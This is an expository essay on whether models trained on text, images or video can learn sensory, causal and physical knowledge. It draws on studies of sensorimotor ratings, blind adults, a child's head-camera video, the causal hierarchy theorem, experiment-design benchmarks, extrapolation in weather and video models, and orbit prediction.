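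### Smell, touch and movement

Colours and places are favourable cases because people often write about them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of about 4,442 words. They compared models' ratings of each word with two existing sets of human ratings. The first, from 829 people, covers seven qualities that do not refer to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. The second, from 3,500 people, comes from *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019). These people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. A typical question is how much one experiences "flower" by smelling.

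Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers compared each model's agreement with people to the agreement between one person and another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons covering seven general qualities, they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

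When the researchers compared whole patterns of similarity between words, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the general qualities, but much worse on movement. Google's two models did badly on both the senses and movement.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement, and the ratings are consistent with both. People may seldom describe their movements (hardly anyone writes down what the throat does when they drink water), in which case more descriptions would help. Alternatively, knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, which would limit what can be learned from any amount of text.

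Ratings may also be an imperfect measure of what a model has learned from text. A model could have absorbed everything botanists have written about scent and still misjudge where most people would put "flower" on a five-point scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on human ratings of English words and evaluated it on a separate set of 1,572 words. Its match with the human pattern of similarities rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on ratings of Dutch words instead raised the English score to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the score for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

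A few thousand ratings could hardly have taught the model what all the other words feel like, so it probably already had much of that knowledge from text or images. Wu and colleagues also presented human judgements as questions and answers instead of ratings, which helped much less. Practice at the rating task seems to have been part of what the model lacked.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar split between what models produce when asked directly and what they produce unprompted. They asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, bodily experience and word association. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations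 and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better. When the researchers instead asked for ratings on a named dimension, such as emotion or sound, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better.

How much can be learned from text also varies by sense. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used word embeddings to predict sensory ratings for invented words, then compared the predictions with people's choices of which invented words suggested each sense. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing and 0.56 for sight, but below 0.2 for smell and touch, too weak to distinguish from chance.

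### Do pictures help?

If these models fall short because they lack sight, training on images should improve them. Xu and colleagues found signs of this. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest for the qualities that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement. The same comparison between Gemini and PaLM gave about 26%. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

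More direct comparisons have not shown that training on images helps. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put over 1,700 questions about the senses to 30 models. Those trained on images did no better than the text-only ones, and models did worst on questions about vision. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, yet before the extra training its visual ratings were its worst, with a correlation of −0.08 with people's. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared models' judgements of similarity with human ones and found agreement rates of 0.57 to 0.69 for text-only models and 0.522 to 0.565 for multimodal ones, which take in images or other media as well as text. That gap may partly reflect harder material, since the researchers suggest that human preferences are harder to match in multimodal settings.

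One possible reason, proposed in *A failure of Imagination*, is that vision-language models do not draw on their visual representations when they work on text. The paper also argues that further training can help. Models may fail to use images even when the images are part of the task. On *FriendBench*, the best model score rose from 56.2% with transcripts to 66.7% with sound, and adding video to the sound did not raise it further. Of the three models tested on sound both with and without video, two did worse with the video. People did better with it, so the video contained useful information that the models missed.

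Training on text can prepare a model to process images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) divides the "visual priors" that models acquire from language, before they process any image, into a perceptual part and a reasoning part. It proposes a training mixture that balances text rich in reasoning with text that describes how things look, so that the model can later make better use of images.

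### People born blind

People who have never seen also learn about appearances from others, and some researchers cite their knowledge of colour as evidence that language can substitute for bodily experience. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). Twenty people born blind and a sighted comparison group ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

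Colour was also the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. If the blind participants had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, for example that a bat has the skin of a mammal but the shape of a bird. Such reasoning gets much right but misses details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group ranked bears above cows.

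The same paper describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. This resembles the models that could rate a quality on request but seldom mentioned it otherwise. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study, also found that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge and differ in the fine detail, most of all about animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared 21 adults blind from birth with 22 sighted adults and found that some of the brain's organisation does not require sight either.

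A blind person is still much better placed than a text-only model to connect new words to the world. In *Language writ large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a description can make this connection only for a learner who has already connected the words in the description. A blind person who has stroked a horse and felt the ridges in corduroy can draw on both experiences when told that a zebra is a striped horse. On Harnad's view, a model trained only on text has no connected words to start from. The colour and map experiments suggest that it can still recover how things relate to each other, although someone outside the model had to link those relations to the true coordinates.

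The model's advantage is that it reads far more than a person does. Frank (2023) estimates that a literate 20-year-old has heard or read up to about 400 million words, a tiny fraction of Llama 3's training text. Blind people learn from that little language with help from their other senses, whatever evolution built in, and the ability to ask questions. Their case shows that people can learn a surprising amount about appearances without sight, but it is weaker evidence about a learner with no senses at all.

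### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that text is too thin a source for learning how the world works, and supports this with an estimate of how much data reaches a four-year-old through the eyes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out an early version. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each:

10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

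The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has taken in about 58 times as much data as the model, a ratio LeCun gives as 50. Reading the model's text would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later version in which LeCun puts both the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child no longer receives more data. Cutting the rate per fibre to one byte a second would give the lower figure for the child. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), a blog post, uses a still lower rate of 474 kilobits a second for all the senses together.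 Over 16,000 hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes, or a sixth of the text in LeCun's first calculation. The highest and lowest estimates for the child differ by a factor of more than 300.

Agreeing on the rate would not resolve the argument, because visual data are highly redundant. One moment looks much like the last, and a small child spends many hours in the same few rooms. LeCun accepts this but considers the redundancy an advantage of video, because self-supervised models learn by predicting one part of the data from another, which is possible only if the parts are related.

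LeCun is right that some redundancy is necessary, but counting bytes is still a poor way to compare how much can be learned from different data. The thousandth hour in the same kitchen takes up as many bytes as the first, but a learner gets much less from it. Much of the detail in video is also unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, and a model that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's proposal, JEPA, has the model predict an abstract description of the scene that leaves out unpredictable detail. By this reasoning, most of the 10¹⁵ bytes are not worth learning. The better measure is how much structure a learner can extract, which is closer to the epiplexity of Finzi and colleagues than to a byte count.

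Text and vision also cover different things. A child watches cloth fold and cups tip over thousands of times, but few people write about such events in any detail. Text also contains facts that no one could learn by looking around a house, such as the dates of the Roman emperors or the mass of the electron.

### Sixty-one hours from one child's camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video used in the study covered about 1% of the child's waking time and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

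The model has one network for images and one for words, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for a frame and an utterance closer together if the two occurred at the same time, and pushes them apart if they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the model gradually learns to associate the word with the sight, without being explicitly taught what a ball is.

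In the main test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching picture out of four, so guessing would score 25%. After training on 61 hours of one child's recordings, the small model was right 61.6% of the time on frames from the same child's recordings, covering 22 concepts. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer accompanied the right frames, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a model of the same general type that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%, about five points higher than the small model.

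The model did much worse outside those surroundings. It scored 34.7% on pictures of 64 kinds of object on a plain white background, while CLIP, which had trained on pictures of this sort, scored 99.4%. The child's camera had recorded nothing like these pictures, but the model still scored above chance, so some of what it had learned carried over to new examples.

Other mistakes came from the way people talk. The adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model confused the two. Vong and colleagues estimate that one picture with a direct label is worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

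Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models do not need as much input as they get. The experiment supports him for a few dozen common nouns, but it did not test grammar, reasoning or knowledge of anything outside the child's life. Bria Long and colleagues later assembled BabyView (2024), a larger collection of children's head-camera video. Models trained on it improved with more video but still performed worse than models trained on curated data, especially in vision.

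Vong and colleagues' model also had help that the number of hours of recordings doesn't reflect. It worked from still frames and written transcripts, and could go through the same recordings repeatedly, which no child can do. Although the model could not turn its head, pick up an object or ask what something was called, the child did these things, so the camera tended to point at things that interested the child and that adults were likely to be talking about.

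## Does a learner need to act as well as watch?

Unlike the model trained on the camera recordings, the child could act as well as watch. Acting can reveal facts that a learner could never establish by watching alone, and it can reduce the number of observations the learner needs.

### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose a machine has two lights, X and Y, each either on (1) or off (0). In world A, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X 90% of the time. In world B, neither light affects the other. A hidden coin sets X exactly, and Y matches the same coin 90% of the time. Both worlds produce these readings:

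| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 0 | 5% | 45% |

A learner that only watches cannot tell which of the two worlds it is in, because both give every possible set of readings the same probability. Even a million readings would not change the odds between them.

Now suppose the learner can force X to 1. In world A, Y then equals 1 with probability 0.9. In world B, forcing X does nothing to the hidden coin, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.5. If the learner forces X on ten times and Y comes on nine times, the odds in favour of world A rise by a factor of

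(0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5) ≈ 40

The hidden coin is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together. Because a confounder may be present, the learner cannot identify the effect of X on Y from readings of the two lights, but it can from trials in which it forces X. It also matters which light the learner forces. A third world, where a coin sets Y and X copies it 90% of the time, produces the same readings. The learner cannot distinguish that world from B by forcing X, but it can by forcing Y.

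### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two lights are not a special case. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, later a 2022 book chapter, proved a general result about what one kind of data can reveal about another. They describe a system by a structural causal model. This consists of hidden background variables with their probabilities, and a rule for each observed variable that computes it from the background variables and other observed ones. Such a model answers questions at three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called the ladder of causation:

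- Association: how likely is Y = 1 when one sees that X = 1?
- Intervention: how likely is Y = 1 if one sets X to 1?
- Counterfactual: given what happened, what would have happened if X had been different?

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one level almost never determines the answers at a higher level. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. Where the variables depend on each other, the proof builds this other model much as in world B, by letting one hidden variable drive all the others. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reached a similar conclusion using a different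 mathematical definition of a negligible set.

Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a learner that can only express questions at one level cannot answer questions at higher levels, however much time, memory or data from its own level it has.

Even perfect experiments leave some questions open. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or half of all patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. The trial would give the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether the treatment prevented a particular patient from recovering.

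Their medical example shows how misleading observation can be. In an imaginary population, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it for hypertension, which in this population occurs only in resistant patients, so it helps most of the people who take it.

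### When watching is enough

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about how the system works, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general ban on learning causes from observation. Causal conclusions do need extra assumptions, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also emphasise. In the drug example, a learner can get the right answer from records if they include hypertension and it knows that nothing else links the doctors' decisions to survival. It can then compare patients with the same symptom:

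| Patients | Share of population | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Without hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each group by its share of the population gives the effect of treating everyone or no one:

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 ≈ 0.40

If nobody had recorded hypertension, the learner could not make this correction. A randomised trial would still give the right answer, because assigning the drug by coin flip makes treatment independent of both the symptom and the resistance. A missing sensor can therefore do much more harm to a learner that only watches than to one that can experiment.

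Patterns among several variables can also reveal causes. If two switches vary independently but each is correlated with a lamp, the lamp does not set the switches, since a common cause would normally make them correlated with each other. This inference assumes that effects do not happen to cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the direction of cause can be identifiable even between two variables, if the relationship is linear, the random variation does not follow a bell curve, and there is no hidden confounder.

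Sometimes circumstances vary a cause almost at random, which researchers call a natural experiment. In 1854, two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London. One drew it from a stretch of the Thames polluted with sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. The customers were otherwise much alike, and the physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses for the first company and 37 for the second. A good reasoner with a large archive might find many natural experiments that people have overlooked, but only where circumstances happened to vary the cause.

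A learner can also read about experiments that other people have done. A language model trained on reports of drug trials receives information about interventions without having intervened. Under the theorem, a learner needs a certain kind of information but doesn't have to gather it itself.

### Choosing one's own trials

Suppose a device responds whenever its dial is above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and a learner must locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the learner always tests the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and ten tests leave a range of 1/2¹⁰, or just under 0.001. If it tests *n* random settings instead, the nearest setting on each side of the threshold is about 1/*n* away on average, so the same precision takes about 1,000 tests. Each further decimal place takes three or four more chosen tests, but ten times as many random ones. Letting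 a learner choose its own examples or trials is called active learning.

The saving is so large because every answer rules out half the remaining possibilities. If the device responded only within one unknown band 0.001 wide, nearly every test would be negative and rule out only about a thousandth of the range. The learner would then need hundreds of tests on average, however well it chose them. The saving also shrinks if the device responds gradually more often as the dial rises, rather than switching on at a sharp threshold. Ten times the precision then takes roughly a hundred times as many tests with either method, and choosing tests well reduces the total only by a fixed factor.

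The learner must also wait for each result before choosing the next test. If every test is a year-long crop trial, ten tests chosen this way take ten years, while 1,000 trials run side by side take one. Two rounds are a reasonable compromise. Thirty-one evenly spaced settings divide the range into 32 parts, and another 31 divide the part containing the threshold into 32 again, which gives the required precision after 62 tests and two years. Choosing the settings saves nothing when the records already contain thousands of them on both sides of the threshold, or when the learner cannot control them.

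### Causal knowledge and how to get it

A learner may not need causal knowledge while conditions stay the same. In both worlds A and B, someone who sees X and bets that Y will match it wins 90% of the time. If somebody then sets X by flipping a new coin, the same bet still wins 90% of the time in A but only 50% in B.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

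The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a tester forces X to 1 and lets the agent choose between a sure payment and a prize of £1 if Y equals 1. A good agent should switch to the sure payment once it exceeds 90p in world A, or 50p in world B, so the switching point reveals the effect of forcing X. Richens and Everitt use the agent's switching points in a similar way, but they vary the mixture of changes to the environment rather than the payment.

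The theorem does not show that an agent must experiment. It assumes that the agent knows what has changed before deciding and that its decisions do not affect the variables it is betting on, and it does not specify how the agent got its causal knowledge. The causal hierarchy theorem implies, however, that the agent cannot have learned this from passive observations without further assumptions.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether watching an expert can teach agents to experiment. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first intervened to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they found and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. A language model trained only to predict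 text could also apply such a strategy when its prompt included a few examples with explanations.

An agent can therefore learn a method of experimenting from passive data, but it must still run the experiments to learn about a new system. Lampinen and colleagues expect actively trained agents to develop more robust strategies than passively trained ones, and they tested their agents in simplified environments.

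### Can language models choose good experiments?

Since 2025, researchers have built simulated worlds with hidden laws to test how well language models experiment. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built *NewtonBench*, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In one task, the law of gravity differs from the real one. The model chooses two masses and the distance between them, then receives the resulting force.

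*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 worlds of moving particles with stranger laws, some involving invisible particles or extra dimensions. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) has models buy experiments on 80 simulated systems and decide for themselves which hidden variables a theory needs. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models have the narrower task of finding the variables that directly affect an outcome. The variables have random names, so a model cannot guess the answer from what they are called.

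*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent *NewtonBench* scores, for three relatively small or fast models.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *NewtonBench*, as run by Yu and colleagues | A formula that matches the hidden law | Muse-Glimmer-30B 66.5%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 37.7% |
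| *DiscoverPhysics* | Accurate predictions and a correct explanation in a single attempt | Claude Opus 4.7 26.4%, GPT-5.5 21.7% |
| *Unsatz* | Accurate predictions, including for untested conditions | GPT-6 Astra 60%, Claude Fable 5.1 48%, seven others 21–30% |
| *Causal Discovery Bench* | Exactly the right set of direct causes | GPT-6 Astra 100% in one comparison, where two other models scored 60% and 53% |

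Results depend heavily on difficulty within each benchmark. In *NewtonBench*, Muse-Glimmer-30B found 94.4% of the easiest laws, but only 12.5% of the hardest laws when they were part of a complex system.

In tests by Wiemann and colleagues, the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better when they chose their own experiments than when the particles were placed at random. The open-weight models did about equally well either way. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, although its predictions continued to get better. The researchers suggest that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. In another failure, a model took measurements at too few moments to detect that a force changed over time.

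Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of the errors in their benchmark to the design of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. Most models failed to hold other variables fixed. If X affects W and W affects Y, then changing X alone will change Y, so X looks like a direct cause of Y even if it is not. To test whether it is, the model must hold W fixed while changing X. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it results from such controlled experiments, compared with 9 when the results came from uncontrolled experiments.

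A budget 125 times larger raised a model's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the model still rarely ran a controlled experiment. The larger budget wasn't necessary, because a standard statistical procedure that screened the variables and ran one controlled comparison for each succeeded in 299 of 300 trials on the ordinary budget. Written instructions led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but they still performed worse than GPT-6 Astra. The 94.5% figure probably understates problems of interpretation, because the scoring assigns each error to the earliest step that failed, and a model that never tests a variable can't misread the result.

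Ji and colleagues found a different weakness, in how the models interpreted their data. For each of the 490 failed investigations, they fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data the model had collected. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 55% of cases, and in another 37% they passed if the fitting began from the true coefficients. The data failed to determine the coefficients in only 9%. Better data rarely helped: when the researchers took worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved and fitted the other models' failed theories to Astra's experiments, only 11 of 197 passed.

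Extra sensors helped, but the models still failed most investigations. When the researchers reran 18 of the worlds with every hidden variable revealed, four models together solved 17 of 72 investigations, up from 8. Models often identified the right variables but wrote the wrong equations for them. They also tended to prefer theories that fitted the data they already had. One revision by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash reduced its error on its own data by 76%, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

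The two studies differ partly because of what they leave for the model to decide. Liu and colleagues fix the form of the answer, so the main difficulty is choosing experiments. Ji and colleagues leave the form open and provide a budget at least two and a half times what a sufficient set of experiments requires. They also discard worlds that the true equations could not solve within that budget. Their finding that models had enough data is therefore partly a result of the design, and it cannot show how often real scientists lack the data they need.

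Models also fail on tasks that don't involve invented laws. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests them on simulations of real laboratories, with most of the results drawn from real data. The best model averages less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error is accepting a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Yu and colleagues found related faults in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of its *NewtonBench* attempts, it made claims that its own data did not support, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it.

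Recognising when the available experiments cannot answer the question is a harder test for an experimenter. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) proposes a benchmark that keeps the same law and changes only how the model may observe it, so that the law is identifiable under one set of conditions but provably not under the other.

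## What happens outside the conditions a system was trained on?

An experiment shows what happens under the conditions tested, but people often most want predictions for other conditions, such as a storm stronger than any on record or an untested combination of genetic changes. A system can fit all its data almost perfectly and still get these cases badly wrong.

### Rules that agree on the data

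Suppose a biologist counts the bacteria in a dish every hour and gets 100, 200, 400 and 800. At least three rules fit these counts to within 1%:

| Rule | Fit at hours 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Prediction at 1.5 hours | Prediction at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every hour | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 283 | 409,600 |
| Doubling that slows towards a ceiling of 100,000 | 100, 200, 399, 794 | 282 | 80,400 |
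| A cubic curve through the four points | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 281 | 29,900 |

The three rules make nearly the same predictions between observations (interpolation), but they diverge beyond them (extrapolation). By hour 12, the highest prediction is nearly fourteen times the lowest.

Very precise counts from the first three hours could rule out some of these rules. But early counts, however many there are, could not rule out a rule under which doubling continues until hour five and then stops. To predict the count at hour 12, the biologist needs either a later count or prior knowledge, such as how much food is in the dish.

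*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a general version of this point, the no-free-lunch theorem. All learning algorithms predict new cases equally well on average if any rule at all could have produced the data. An algorithm succeeds because of its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some rules over others when the data fit more than one. Inductive bias is the learner's prior as it shows up in behaviour.

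When the data have several variables, the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is less obvious. Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines it by the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. With two variables, this is the area inside a string pulled tight around the points. In weather data, a day can therefore lie outside the hull because its combination of temperature and humidity is new, even if each value is familiar.

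When there are many variables, new cases often fall outside the range of the data. If a case has a 99% chance of being within the observed range on each of 100 independent variables, the chance that it is within range on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most of these departures are small and harmless. Ord notes that distance from the data also matters, and that a different rule may apply far from it.

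### Storms stronger than any in the data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a weather model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created artificial gray swans by removing real storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. The data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, the same reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF's models use.

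They measured each storm by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The experiment used five training sets:

- the full data
- a set without any moment at which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- a control set of the same size that kept every strong storm and lost other moments at random
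- a set without strong storms in the western Pacific
- a set without strong storms in the North Atlantic

Sun and colleagues trained 25 models, five on each set, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. Almost all forecasts from the full and control models showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. The models trained without strong tropical storms all predicted that Lee would weaken at first. They then kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals throughout the five-day forecast, which would have led people to expect a Category 3 storm.

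The other storms followed the same pattern. Even when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models weakened it towards the strengths in that data. The control models did well with equally little data, so the failure came from a gap in coverage rather than the smaller quantity. Standard measures of accuracy did not reveal the failure, because all three kinds of model had similar scores for global weather, storm tracks and weaker storms.

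The training data without strong tropical storms still contained storms at higher latitudes with equally low pressures, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour. Low pressure therefore goes with strong wind much more consistently in the tropics.

Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean helped. The models trained without the western Pacific's strong storms correctly predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and did about as well as the full models on 3 of them. The models trained without the North Atlantic's strong storms also did much better than those trained with no strong tropical storms. The western Pacific is the harder test because it accounted for about 51% of the storms removed from the global set, compared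 with 9% for the North Atlantic.

FourCastNet is an early AI weather model, and newer ones forecast cyclones better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several of them with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. One called FGN gave more accurate probabilities for a storm's position in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, still tended to underestimate peak winds. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and both models' wind strengths remained close to ERA5's even though their developers had trained them further on better data.

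Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong storms from training, so their results do not show whether the newer models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed. Zhang and colleagues report in another 2026 paper that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do.

### Balls outside the training range

Weather is complicated enough that a failure to extrapolate could have many causes. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran a much simpler test with simulated videos of coloured balls. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. A model was given the first three frames, which were enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

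Larger models and more training videos improved predictions within the range of speeds and sizes used in training. For a ball moving at constant speed, the best model's average speed error within that range was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method alone produced. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. A medium-sized model trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos had errors outside the range of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358, so a hundredfold increase in data did little to improve those predictions.

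The models' mistakes suggest that they were imitating the nearest training example instead of applying a general rule, which Kang and colleagues call "case-based" behaviour. A model trained only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 tended to slow down or speed up a ball moving at a speed in between, to match the training videos. Another model, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed the direction of a slow ball, probably because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match in its training data. A model trained on blue squares and red balls turned a blue ball into a square as soon as the given frames ended.

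Putting some of the missing speeds back into the training data, without increasing the number of videos, made the model much better at handling the speeds still missing. In collisions, it predicted unseen pairs of speeds well if they lay inside the convex hull of the training data but badly if they lay outside it.

The models could also learn to combine familiar things in new ways. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gave 70 possible combinations. A large model trained on six combinations produced physically implausible videos 67% of the time when tested on new ones. The rate fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. The number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, so this experiment does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more variety, but the experiment with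 missing speeds suggests that variety itself matters.

Some errors came from the images themselves. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a one-pixel difference, and a model cannot reliably predict the outcome if the image does not show whether the ball or the gap is larger.

Video models now produce far more realistic footage, but more recent work still finds weaknesses in their physics. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that they reproduce patterns that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, without enforcing the laws behind them. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a partial remedy in which the developers supply the law themselves, by rewarding a model when falling or sliding objects move with constant acceleration. This led to a modest improvement in extrapolation, reducing errors by roughly 7 to 10% on faster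 throws, higher drops and steeper ramps than those in training.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict its usual cases almost perfectly without having learned the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation.

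They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

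where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. If the model had already worked out something equivalent to this law, it should have picked up the new task easily. Instead, its predictions were poor.

The researchers next used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the model's predictions implied. Five samples of simulated solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's law every time.

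The comparison was somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Its mass does move the sun, but a planet like Jupiter moves it by only about 0.005 of the Earth–Sun distance, and the model received positions rounded to about 0.014 of that distance. For many planets, the training data may therefore not have revealed the mass that the formula requires. But this would not explain why some of the formulas omitted distance.

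A similar result with the board game Othello suggests another explanation. Models trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal next moves right. They had learned as much about the board as the training task required. Predicting the next point on an orbit may not require a concept of force either.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model had failed because of how it was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the model treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones. It never formed an accurate map of space, so it could not calculate the distance used in Newton's law of gravitation.

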